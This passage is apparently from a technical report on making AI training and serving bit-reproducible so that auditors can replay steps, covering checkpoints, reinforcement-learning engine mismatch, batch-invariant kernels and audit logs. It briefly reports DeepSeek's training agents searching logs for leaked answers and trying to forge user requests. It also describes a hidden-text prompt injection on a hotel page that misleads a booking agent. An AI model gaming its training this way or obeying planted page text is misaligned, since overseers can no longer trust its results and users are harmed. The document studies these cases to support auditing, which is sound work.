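The training speed of another large model gives an estimate of the GPU time for one step. In *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (2026), the EUROPA consortium of the company Domyn and two Fraunhofer research institutes describes test runs of a 952-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on the European supercomputer JUPITER. The runs reached about 1,300 tokens per second per GPU on 384 GPUs, which together held one copy of the model. At that speed, a step of 94.4 million tokens takes about 20 GPU-hours,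 or a little over three minutes on all 384. The table uses this estimate for a run of 350,000 steps with 10 TB checkpoints.

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Average replay to check one step | Time on 384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35,000 | 350 PB | 5.5 steps | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 3,500 | 35 PB | 50.5 steps | 2.7 hours |
| 350 | 1,000 | 10 PB | 175.5 steps | 9 hours |
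| 1,000 | 350 | 3.5 PB | 500.5 steps | 26 hours |
| 3,500 | 100 | 1 PB | 1,750.5 steps | 3.8 days |

These times are rough estimates. V4-Pro uses about 1.5 times as many parameters per token as the model on JUPITER, so its steps would take longer, and the estimates don't include any slowdown from determinism.

For a single disputed step, even the last row looks acceptable, since four days on 384 GPUs is about half a percent of the whole run. Random sampling requires far more replay. If an auditor picked 1,000 steps at random and there were only 100 checkpoints, each interval would contain about ten of those steps, and reaching them all would mean replaying about 90 percent of the run. The auditor could check only the first step after each checkpoint, which needs no extra replay, but an operator who knew this could cheat on the other steps.

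The auditor could instead choose which states to keep while the run is under way. The operator would hold the state before each step until it had committed to the state after that step. A random draw, made only after that commitment, would decide whether to save or delete the earlier state. A thousand saved states would still take about 10 petabytes, but each would let the auditor check one step directly. All 1,000 checks would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 0.3 percent of the run. The operator would need room for a second copy of the state at every step, which may slow training.

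The operator can also save storage by doing the extra replay itself. It keeps the hash of every step but only a few checkpoints, and recreates the state before the disputed step on request. The auditor checks the hash of that state against the log and then recomputes only the disputed step. This works only if the operator's replay is bit-exact, because otherwise the recreated state would not match the committed hash.

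All of these checks take far more hardware than Open-1B's. An auditor needs hundreds of GPUs or software that moves the model through a smaller machine piece by piece. The audit would run on a well-funded institution's hardware or, under supervision, on the operator's own cluster.

### Restarts, new cluster sizes and new software

The table describes a run that goes from the first step to the last without restarting. Real runs restart, and each restart adds to the log.

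DeepSeek's system was designed to go back a short way automatically when the loss jumped, then continue in a different mode, called anticipatory routing, before returning to normal training. If a run reaches step 1,000 and goes back to step 980, steps 981 to 1,000 happen twice, and only the second attempt at them contributes to the finished model. The log has to show which checkpoint each attempt started from, what changed, and which attempt counted. It should also include the abandoned steps, like the failed attempts after a chip error.

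Anticipatory routing also changes what a checkpoint must contain. In this mode, the model assigns tokens to experts using its weights from some steps earlier and uses its current weights for everything else. DeepSeek computes these assignments in advance and stores them. An auditor who starts a replay while this mode is on therefore needs either the stored assignments in addition to the current state, or an earlier checkpoint from which to recompute them. For V4-Pro's largest batches, the assignments would take about 66 GB per step at two bytes per expert choice.

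Other settings changed on a schedule. DeepSeek increased the batch size, lengthened the training texts in stages from 4,000 tokens to a million, and switched from ordinary to selective attention partway through. An auditor checking one step needs the settings that applied at that step.

Changing the number of GPUs affects both the data and the arithmetic. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) reports a test of a data loader called Zephon, in which a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 16 GPUs and then resumed from step 150 on 8, 32 and 64. Every change gave the model a different sequence of text with a standard loader, but with Zephon the hash of every batch matched the original run.

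The order of the training text affected the model's scores. Training from scratch on different numbers of GPUs changed the scores on one benchmark suite by up to 0.82 points with the standard loader, compared with 0.05 with Zephon.

Identical batches can still produce different weights, because the order in which the cluster adds up gradients depends on its size. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) removes a related dependence from inference by adding numbers in one fixed tree, however many GPUs share a matrix multiplication. The deterministic modes from NVIDIA and AMD don't make results independent of the number of GPUs, and AMD tells users to keep that number and the division of work the same. An operator who uses such a mode has to log both after every restart, and an auditor has to reproduce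 or imitate each layout in turn.

Software upgrades are harder to avoid during a long training run. Zhou and colleagues describe production training as taking weeks and relying on software that changes rapidly. An auditor may not be able to rebuild the original software years later from version numbers alone, so the operator should keep a complete copy of each version, including the compiler and the GPU drivers.

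A software upgrade doesn't necessarily change the output bits. DeepSeek writes most of its smaller kernels in TileLang, a language whose compiler can follow the same simplification rules and order of addition as a handwritten kernel, so programmers can compare the two bit for bit. An operator could test every upgrade in a similar way by running the old and new versions for a few steps from the same checkpoint and logging whether the hashes match. If they don't, the operator has to record the step at which the version changed, and the auditor has to switch versions at the same step.

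AMD has automated part of this work. A test compares its list of special DeepSeek-V4 kernels with the source code and fails whenever a programmer adds a kernel that nobody has checked for determinism.

### Deterministic kernels without a public log

*DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels that DeepSeek built for its own use. The company has released the finished weights, but to replay a training step, an outsider would also need the training text, the states before and after the step, the random numbers used for rounding and the exact software. *DeepSeek-V4* describes no log of these items and no replay by anyone outside the company. It also reports no results from a test in which DeepSeek repeated part of the run and compared the bits, which would be the most direct evidence that the kernels work together as intended. Even if they do, faulty chips would have caused occasional mismatches in such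 a test.

DeepSeek has published its matrix-multiplication library and a kernel for mixture-of-experts layers, so other programmers can test whether those parts produce identical bits on every run. Such tests are useful but limited, because a single atomic addition left elsewhere in the code would be enough to make a replay fail.

After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. In that last stage, as in reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it has generated itself. To replay those stages from the weights and prompts alone, an auditor would have to reproduce both the text generation and the training exactly.

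## Unimatch: matching bits in reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the text exists before the run starts, so the log only has to identify it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training text. It attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then makes the next attempts. One different bit can change a token, which can change the rest of the attempt, its score, the next weights and every later attempt.

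Operators also split the work between two programs, or engines. A rollout engine such as vLLM generates answers one token at a time, in a batch that changes as answers finish. A trainer such as NVIDIA's Megatron Core processes whole answers at once, in forward and backward passes. Both compute the probability of every token from the same weights. The training method assumes that the two engines' probabilities match, but they usually differ because each engine has its own kernels, batch sizes and division of work among GPUs.

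Some attempts also involve running code, searching the web or asking another model for a grade. Many attempts run at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order. An auditor can't recompute the results of these steps or the finishing order from the weights.

Researchers at Tencent, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions published *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* in November 2026. Their system, Unimatch, makes the two engines compute identical probabilities at close to normal speed. This removes one obstacle to an audit but doesn't make a whole run replayable.

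### How much the engines disagree

For each token, the trainer typically computes a ratio to find out how much the model has changed since it generated the answer:

ratio = probability in the trainer now / probability in the rollout engine at the time

Before the first update, the ratio should be exactly 1. If the rollout engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer computes 0.45 from the same weights, the ratio is 0.9, and the trainer treats the model as if it had already changed.

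*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model. The rollout engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers", but the trainer assigned a higher probability to a colon and a line break than to "that". For most tokens in the study, the rollout engine and the trainer assigned nearly the same probability, but for a few the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7. Such differences can keep an update from having its intended effect. In a small test, the probabilities of 17.3 percent of tokens moved in the opposite direction from the one the reward called for.

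The Tencent group measured the disagreement between the rollout engine and the trainer on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. For a typical token, it was 65 to 96 percent as large as the change from one training step. The disagreements don't cancel out over a long answer, because the rollout engine more often samples tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the trainer does.

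An auditor couldn't solve the problem by accepting small differences in the probabilities, because a harmless change in the last bit looks almost as large as a switch to different software. Changing one number in the first layer's input by the smallest possible amount shifted the probabilities of the following tokens by 69 to 91 percent of the full disagreement between the engines.

### Two ways to make the split irrelevant

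Most of the disagreement comes from sums that the engines divide differently. Suppose a GPU keeps three significant digits and one output of a layer is the sum of 1000, 4.2, 4.3 and 3.9:

One GPU: ((1000 + 4.2) + 4.3) + 3.9 = 1000

Two GPUs: (1000 + 4.2) + (4.3 + 3.9) = 1010

The small numbers survive the rounding only if some of them are added together first.

Unimatch's first technique, structural elimination, avoids partial sums. With two GPUs, Unimatch gives each one half of the layer's outputs to compute in full, rather than half of every sum. The first GPU computes all of the sum above and gets 1000. The second computes a different output, say 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 140. The system then puts 1000 and 140 side by side without adding them, so the first output is 1000 however many GPUs share the layer.

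The drawback is that every GPU needs all the inputs. With two to eight GPUs, this way of splitting matrix multiplications sends 2.0 to 2.3 times as much data as the usual one. Unimatch hides most of the delay by sending each finished block of outputs while the GPU computes the next.

Some sums have to stay split. In a mixture-of-experts layer, for example, the experts sit on different GPUs because their weights take up so much memory. For these sums, Unimatch uses arithmetic elimination. It converts each term to a whole multiple of a common unit and adds the integers. With a unit of 1, the four numbers become 1000, 4, 4 and 4:

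((1000 + 4) + 4) + 4 = 1012

(1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1012

Unimatch then converts the total back to floating point, which in this example rounds it once, to 1010. Open-1B relied on the same property of integers for most of its matrix multiplication. Unimatch leaves the multiplication in ordinary floating point and uses integers only to combine the results.

The unit is hard to choose because it must be set before all the terms exist. If it is too large, small terms vanish, and if it is too small, the total overflows. The GPU that holds a token calculates an upper limit on the experts' outputs from the size of the token's numbers and a constant for each expert. It derives the unit from this limit and sends the unit with the token. The totals are 32-bit integers, but nearly all of them fit in 16 bits, so Unimatch normally sends only 16 bits and adds the rest when needed (about 2 in 100,000 cases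 at most).

Attention needs a different solution. For a token that gives earlier tokens the scores xⱼ, where vⱼ is the information each of them contributes, the output is

Σ e^(xⱼ − c) vⱼ / Σ e^(xⱼ − c)

The constant c cancels out, so in exact arithmetic any value gives the same answer. Software usually sets c to the largest score to prevent overflow, but a GPU that holds only part of a long text can't determine the largest score from that part alone. Unimatch uses the largest score in the token's own block of 128 tokens, which both engines can compute from the start. It adds the terms as 64-bit integers and keeps additional totals for the rare terms that are too large. In a test on 12.6 million rows of attention scores, 99.57 percent needed no additional totals.

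### Three hundred steps with and without a match

The main test used 64 NVIDIA H20 GPUs and 300 steps of training on mathematics problems. The rollout engine split matrix multiplications among four GPUs and the trainer split them between two, so the two engines would normally have added numbers in different orders. With Unimatch, they computed the same probability for each of 16.6 billion generated tokens, whereas the unmodified engines disagreed on 88.2 percent of tokens.

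The table compares the runs on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. "Capped correction" multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its two probabilities, with the ratio limited to 2. Step times are relative to the unmodified engines, and Unimatch's range covers two models.

| Method | Accuracy at step 300 | Step time |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified engines | 2.2% | 1× |
| Capped correction | 4.0% | 1.15–1.21× |
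| Several corrections combined, from step 200 | 35.8% | 1.35–1.47× |
| Unimatch | 36.7% | 0.98–1.04× |

The unmodified run had reached 34.3 percent before it collapsed. The capped correction delayed the collapse by only 20 steps.

The group ran each method only once, so chance may have affected the timing of the collapse. But *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports a similar collapse with the same model and the same set of training problems. In that paper, the unmodified run's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while a run with matching engines reached 0.753.

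Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, removed the mismatch from a 35-billion-parameter model and saw no meaningful gain in reward, but that test lasted only 50 steps. Unimatch and the unmodified engines also trained almost identically for the first 120 steps. Matching bits therefore seems to matter mainly in longer runs. The combined corrections can also prevent a collapse, but they can't replace matching bits in an audit because the engines still produce different results.

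Unimatch also has drawbacks that step time doesn't measure. The trainer's peak memory rose by 21 to 34 percent. Any new operation with a sum that depends on the order of addition needs new kernels in both engines. The bits match only if the GPUs give the same result for each instruction, and the current software is written for one generation of NVIDIA chips.

### The cost of an agreed order

Earlier systems made both engines add in the same order. One of them, TBIK by Zhang and colleagues, adds numbers in a fixed tree. If four GPUs share a sum, each computes one branch of the tree, and a single GPU doing all the work follows the same branches. In a test with twelve combinations of batch size and GPU count, an 8-billion-parameter model gave twelve different answers per competition problem with ordinary kernels, about eight with batch-invariant kernels, and one with TBIK. In a small reinforcement-learning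 run, the share of correct answers reached 73 percent with TBIK and 60 percent with ordinary kernels.

VeXact, the system behind *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, is a reference for measuring the effects of mismatch. Its rollout engine uses the same model code and kernels as the trainer. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an earlier run in which engineers checked every kernel call in both engines' forward passes.

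| System | Slowdown | Test |
|---|---|---|
| TBIK | 1.22–1.63×, generation only | 8 billion parameters, 4 GPUs |
| vLLM with the trainer TorchTitan | 2.4×, whole run | 1.7 billion parameters, one machine |
| IsoExec | 1.25×, training step including generation | 35 billion parameters, 8 GPUs |
| VeXact | 7.31–10.88×, training step including generation | 30 and 35 billion parameters, 64 GPUs |

The Tencent group's statement that an agreed order can reduce training throughput by up to 91 percent comes from the last row (1 − 1/10.88 = 0.91). The group measured VeXact on its own cluster, with a rollout engine that did not split matrix multiplications, long texts or experts among GPUs, so the figure is the worst case for a system designed for diagnosis. Jiang's 25 percent overhead corresponds to a 20 percent loss of throughput, but it was measured on a single machine.

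Even with faster kernels, the trainer and the rollout engine couldn't always follow an agreed order. Some trainers divide a long answer among GPUs according to its final length, which isn't determined until the rollout engine finishes generating the answer.

### Matching engines and repeatable runs

A run can repeat exactly even if its generation and training engines compute different values, provided that each engine gives the same bits every time. The documentation for vime, a framework that combines vLLM and Megatron, lists settings for such a run, including batch-invariant generation, a deterministic mode in the trainer and a fixed method for collectives. The example script trains a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Nobody appears to have published a comparable repeat of a large run in which generation and training overlap.

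Conversely, the engines can agree on every token even when rerunning the training gives different results. Unimatch guarantees identical bits only in the forward pass. Its trainer uses the usual backward kernel for attention, so its attention gradients still depend on how the trainer divides long texts. The group ran its 300-step test only once, so it had no second set of final weights to compare.

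The simplest way to replay a run is to rerun only the trainer and treat the answers and scores as recorded input. The auditor then needs the training state, the tokens, the scores and any rollout probabilities used in the update. If the trainer is deterministic, replaying a step this way is much like replaying a step of pre-training. At four bytes per token, the 16.6 billion tokens in Unimatch's main test would take up only 66 GB.

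But the replay would also match if the operator had written some of the answers by hand or changed the scores. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a chain of hashes covering every recorded action and update, and acknowledges the same limit. Matching the original model's performance is not enough either. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes training a fresh copy on a run's saved answers to recover the original's performance, without requiring the same weights.

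The auditor therefore also has to check that the model produced the answers. This normally means regenerating each answer, one token at a time, on a copy of the rollout engine. It would take much less computing time if the trainer and rollout engine matched bit for bit, because the auditor could run the finished answer through the trainer in one pass to get the probabilities at every position. The auditor could then apply the recorded random numbers to check whether the model would have picked each token.

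*Gumbel Substitution* (2026) uses a tolerant version of this check for rollouts from untrusted providers. The trainer compares its own token picks with the provider's and accepts an answer if at least 90 percent match, counting only positions where no token was nearly certain. The trainer also limits how far any one token may deviate. A dishonest provider could still change some tokens within these limits. If the engines matched bit for bit, the trainer could require every token to match.

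### What the log has to add

For a full replay, including the answers and scores, the log needs several things besides the code, settings and training state:

- the tokens of every answer and the random seeds used to pick them;
- the version of the weights that produced each token;
- the tasks, the graders and the scores;
- every result that a tool or website returned;
- the answers used in each training step, in order, and the answers the system discarded.

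Published systems record various parts of this, mostly to recover from interruptions or to find bugs.

DeepSeek saves each token as soon as the model generates it, so that an interrupted answer can continue. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that restarting interrupted answers with new random numbers would teach the model to write shorter answers, because short ones are more likely to finish before an interruption. Restarting from the same seed would avoid this if generation were deterministic and batch-invariant, but the model would have to generate the same tokens again.

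The saved record has to contain tokens because they can't always be recovered from the text. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a production system for reinforcement learning, notes that the program around the model may reformat a tool call or drop earlier reasoning, so converting the text back could give tokens the model never produced. Miles therefore keeps the original tokens and their probabilities. It can also record which experts processed each token, which takes about 60 MB for an answer of 32,000 tokens, versus about 0.13 MB for the tokens themselves. An auditor who can repeat the forward pass exactly can recompute which experts were used.

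Seeds are enough for exact replay only if the auditor can also reproduce the conditions of generation. *ScaleRLT* (2026) reports that replay with the recorded batches, schedule and kernel matched in all 167 tests. With a different kernel, the probabilities never matched, even though the tokens were the same.

In Miles, as in many large systems, the rollout engines keep generating while the trainer works. When new weights arrive, an unfinished answer normally continues with them, so different parts of it can come from different weight versions. Miles tracks these versions to discard answers that are too old, but an auditor would also need the weights themselves to check the answers. One of Miles's methods for sending weights to the rollout engines writes only the bytes that changed since the previous version and adds checksums of the result. An operator could keep these files instead of a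 full copy of the weights from every step.

An auditor has to check the scores as well as the answers. *Roller* (2026) describes a system that stores scores separately and ties each run to hashes of its tasks, settings and software images. If the grader is a program, the auditor can rerun it but may get a different result. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports that a filter based on three repeated runs removed 166 of 2,438 coding tasks, mostly because their tests depended on things like the order of items in a set or the time zone. If the grader is a model, the auditor has to replay that model too. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, a model judge can reject answers that passed the automatic checks.

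*DeepSeek-V4* describes an ordered log of every tool command and its result. After an interruption, DeepSeek's system returned the recorded results instead of running the commands again, much as rr does with files. This matters for commands that do harm if they run twice, such as one that adds a line to a file. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), the company has since moved unfinished attempts outside the training job, where they survive interruptions, so recovery no longer needs the command log. An operator that keeps such a log only for convenience may stop keeping it, so an auditor can't count on it.

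The model in training may also interfere with the log. DeepSeek found that its agents searched the logs for leaked answers and tried to forge user requests, so it restricted the agents' access.

Recorded tool results are enough for a replay, but they don't show that the tool returned them. To check a result by running the command again, the auditor needs the files and running programs as they were when it first ran. *Belayer* (2026) describes snapshots of both, matched to the text the model had seen. A website may have changed or disappeared, so unless someone else kept a copy, the auditor has only the operator's record.

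The order of the answers depends on timing. Miles's trainer takes whichever groups of answers have finished, and the system drops groups that took too long, failed a filter or came from outdated weights. RadixArk lists counts of groups dropped for lateness or age among the measurements for each step, but an auditor would also need to know which groups were dropped and what they contained. Otherwise, an operator could steer the model by discarding answers it didn't like, even though every answer left in the log would be genuine.

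## Serving a model so that the same request gives the same bits

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The temperature was zero, so the model always took the most probable token and the answers should have been identical. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers diverged further after that, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

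The lab blamed changes in batch size, not the random timing of GPU threads. When it switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. That is strong evidence that batch size was the cause for this model and server, but it isn't the only possible cause. In *BLOCKLOCK*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeated a single request on its own on an H100 and got different answers until they switched off one of NVIDIA's attention kernels. At the 280th token, one candidate's score had dropped from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead.

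### One order for every batch size

Three kinds of operation in a forward pass add up long lists of numbers, and the lab had to make each of them batch-invariant.

Normalization rescales a token's numbers by their typical size, which takes one sum per token. The simplest way to keep the result bit-identical is never to split that sum among cores. This can leave some cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

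For a matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into tiles, and each core computes all the sums in a tile. A small batch again gives too few tiles to occupy every core. Ordinary libraries then split the sums across cores or switch to a different tensor-core instruction, which may add the terms in a different order. The lab avoided both changes by compiling one configuration and using it for every matrix shape, which lost about 20 percent of performance compared with NVIDIA's library.

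Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier text, and the server keeps the results for that text in a cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, it uses five blocks (32, 32 and 16, then 32 and 16). If all 128 tokens are new, it uses four. The lab's version writes the new tokens into the cache first, so it uses four blocks in both cases.

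With long texts and few requests, the kernel also has to split the sum, or most of the GPU would be idle. The usual method picks the number of pieces that fills the GPU, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 under one load and two of 500 under another. The lab instead fixed the piece size at 256 tokens, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 followed by one of 232.

### From twice the time to a few percent

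The first batch-invariant kernels were slow. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one GPU. With the new kernels it took 55 seconds, which fell to 42 after the lab improved the attention kernel. The lab had not put much effort into speed.

vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving engine, have since built deterministic modes on this work. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, tested both on four H100s with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Compared with the same engine's standard settings, each output token took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long in SGLang's mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. The most extreme figures come from servers that were falling behind, with a queue that kept growing. On an easier test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100, SGLang's mode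 added 39 to 49 percent to the median time for a whole answer.

SGLang's mode had 1.76 times the throughput on the 2026 version that Xin and colleagues used as on an older one, though some of that gain may come from general improvements to the engine. Both modes are slow mainly because they use one conservative kernel for each operation at every load.

DeepSeek uses two attention kernels that give the same bits. The first runs each request on one core. On a GPU with 100 cores and 110 requests, the first 100 requests would finish together, and then 90 cores would sit idle while ten handled the rest. The second kernel puts several cores on each of the last ten requests but adds in the same order as the first. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the remaining overhead negligible, without giving a measurement.

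### Keeping the fast kernels

Several systems from 2026 avoid most of the slowdown by controlling how the server uses ordinary kernels.

*LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens quickly, without guaranteeing determinism, and then checks them. After, say, 64 tokens, the server recomputes them in a fixed shape. If the 41st token differs, the server discards it and everything after it, then continues from the verified text. Only requests that need determinism are checked. In *CORUN*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the server discarded 18 percent of tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model and 45 percent with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The higher rate is probably because a tiny difference can send a token to different experts.

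For an audit by random sampling, every request has to be replayable, because the auditor picks requests after the server has answered them.

CoRun, the system by Zhao and colleagues, relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most fast kernels give a request the same bits wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the shape of the batch stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in a batch of constant size, such as 256 places, padding any that are empty. This works well when the server is busy, but with a single active request, padding to more than 64 places made CoRun slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The evidence that CoRun is deterministic is thin, since the test covered only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight output tokens per prompt.

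BlockLock, from Qi and colleagues, processes prompts together but sorts them by length and pads each to a standard width, so another user's longer prompt can no longer change the input shape. The guarantee holds only when the number of requests per batch is fixed, and Qi and colleagues haven't tested BlockLock on mixture-of-experts models.

Detent builds on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the engine chooses among them differently for different batches. The batch may affect how many pieces the engine splits attention into, which tuned settings it uses for the experts, or how it adds up results from several GPUs. Xin and colleagues rewrote these decisions as small programs and used a solver to find the fewest values they had to fix to stop the batch from affecting the choice of kernel. Six values were enough for the Llama model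 and nine for the Qwen3 model. A tuner then searches for the fastest settings for the expected traffic.

The table compares each time with the same engine's time in standard mode. The LLM-42 figures combine two ratios that Xin and colleagues report for their own port of the system.

| System | Test | Time | Existing deterministic mode in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42, 2% of requests protected | Llama, 8 billion parameters, one H100 | 1.2–1.3× | 1.4–1.5× (SGLang) |
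| LLM-42, all requests protected | Same | 4.1–5.4× | 1.4–1.5× (SGLang) |
| CoRun | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, one token for each of 32 requests | 1.7× | 4.6× (vLLM) |
| BlockLock | Qwen3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, four requests at a time | 1.05–1.07× | 2.3–2.4× (vLLM) |
| Detent | Llama and Qwen3, 70 and 30 billion parameters, four H100s | 1.04–1.17× | 1.67–10.3× (both) |

Each group tested its own system under conditions that suit it. For example, Qi and colleagues found BlockLock about three times as fast as a CoRun-style server, but with only four requests at a time. Detent has the most convincing result for a large service because it ran on several GPUs under realistic loads. But its speed depends on the traffic staying as expected. With settings tuned for short chats, the Qwen3 model took up to 4.17 times as long on long documents as it did with settings tuned for those documents.

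Xin and colleagues also measured how much the load affects users. They gave standard SGLang 1,319 school mathematics problems under three loads. With the Qwen3 model, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the text never changed. Detent produced identical text under the two heavier loads, where it split attention the same way.

### Defining what must not matter

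Besides changing the batch, a server may read a long prompt all at once or in chunks, reuse cached work or redo it, and read a token as part of a prompt or generate it. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines deterministic inference to cover all these variations. For a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and starting random state must get identical scores for every candidate token at each position both reach, whatever else the server does.

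By this definition, the existing deterministic modes sometimes fail. Qin and colleagues tested vLLM's and SGLang's modes with two attention kernels each. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three of the four combinations passed every comparison. On Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, all four failed in every category of comparison. One of vLLM's combinations matched on 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, on none of 90 between chunk sizes, and on 5 of 384 between reading and generating the same text. Part of the cause is that Gemma's attention covers only a limited window of text in some layers, and how the kernel handles that window depends on the longest text in the batch.

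An auditor can check a finished answer in one quick pass only if the model computes the same bits when reading the answer as when generating it. The failure on Gemma shows that operators can't assume a setting guarantees this just because its name includes "deterministic".

Vosti, an engine built by Qin and colleagues, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It has a machine-checked proof in two parts. The first shows that the engine's scheduling and caching never change the inputs to a request's computation, and the second shows that the kernels do the same operations in the same order. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and 65,000 lines of proof. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. On one H200 GPU, Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

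Determinism doesn't imply correctness. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that returns only zeros would satisfy their definition.

### What the log still needs

With a batch-invariant server, the log can leave out some of what Verma lists, namely the other requests in the batch and their order of arrival. An operator that keeps its ordinary serving software still has to record both. Either way, some entries need particular care:

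- The exact model version. Joshi and colleagues note that providers may put new weights behind an unchanged model name. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer to help users notice changes, but promises only mostly consistent results. A hash of the weights would be more informative.
- The whole prompt as the model received it, including text that the user never sees. In its highest reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V4 adds an instruction ahead of the operator's own. It also drops the model's earlier reasoning from ordinary conversations but keeps it when the model is using tools, so the visible conversation is not enough to rebuild the input.
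- The random seed and the sampling settings. CoRun ties the random state to the request because requests change places as others finish. In SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded answers changed in all 20 of Xin and colleagues' tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method. There, the log would need the other requests' settings too.
- Cache reuse and chunk sizes, unless the operator has shown that they don't affect the bits.
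- The settings of the deterministic system itself, such as CoRun's batch size, BlockLock's row width or Detent's fixed values. Changing them can change the bits.

### When the model uses tools

An agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools) also depends on inputs from outside the server, such as search results, files, messages from other people or the time of day. The auditor can't recompute these, so the log has to store them, as in reinforcement learning. It needs to include each result as the model received it, its position in the session, and the descriptions of the tools available at the time.

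Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to book the cheapest hotel near a conference. The agent opens a page that lists Hotel A at €90 and Hotel B at €80. The page also contains white text on a white background telling AI agents that Hotel B has closed. The agent books Hotel A. By Thursday the text is gone, and the user wants to know why the agent paid more.

If the log held only the page's address, the auditor would have to rerun the session with the live page. The model would book Hotel B, which doesn't match the log, and the operator would look dishonest. With the saved page and the logged seed, the model produces the same tokens as on Monday, and the auditor can read the hidden line in the saved text. The auditor can also delete the line from a copy of the page and rerun the session. If the model then books Hotel B, the line probably caused the mistake, and a few more runs with other seeds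 would show whether the difference is reliable.

The match doesn't prove that the page contained the line on Monday. To prove that, the auditor needs a copy from someone else, such as a web archive.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes signed records for interactions between agents. Each record contains hashes of the input and output and a hash linking it to the previous record, so nobody can alter an old entry without detection. An investigator can then find the step at which poisoned text entered a session. The records contain only hashes, to protect privacy, so someone still has to keep the text. If a website doesn't sign its content, its operator can also later deny having published it.

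Agents often pass work to other agents, and Zhou proves that a single unverifiable agent breaks verification for every agent after it. If agent B is unverifiable and sits between A and C, an auditor can replay C from its recorded input but can't tell whether B should have produced that input. This is a practical problem when the agents use different providers. In 15,120 comparisons of nine models from seven providers, Zhou found that the least repeatable model varied 5.8 times as much as the most repeatable.

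Used in reverse, the formula for random sampling limits how many of an agent's steps could be wrong. If n randomly chosen steps all pass, and p is the share of steps that would fail a replay, the auditor can conclude that

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the accepted risk of being wrong. With 300 passes and a 5 percent risk, at most about 1 percent of the steps would fail.

### Varied answers that still replay

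Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic inference in principle. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a server that always returns the same one hides the others. In their experiments, testing one deterministic answer per prompt underestimated the risk of harmful output, because some failures appeared only when they sampled many answers and reworded the prompts. They add that an attack that works once on a deterministic server will work every time.

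This is a good argument against judging a model by its most probable answer, but a server can pick tokens at random and remain replayable if the random numbers come from a logged seed. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers with each of three models at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. All of the answers replayed bit for bit, even when batching and cache use differed. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, although their definition of bitwise determinism rules out both.

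Seeds can make rare failures easier to study. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 200 attempts, while its most probable answer is safe. At temperature zero, a tester would never see the dangerous answer. With 1,000 different seeds, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3 percent. The tester can then use the logged seed to reproduce that answer exactly.

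A dishonest operator could generate answers with many seeds, return the answer it prefers, and log the seed that produced it, and the replay would match. To rule this out, an operator could commit in advance to a secret value and a rule that computes each seed from that value and the request's number.

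## Recomputing ordinary inference from a short record

An operator can make serving deterministic by changing the kernels or how the server forms batches, but this usually slows the server. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left the serving software alone and recorded the conditions that determine how it rounds. An auditor who knows these conditions can repeat the computation bit for bit, sometimes without owning a GPU.

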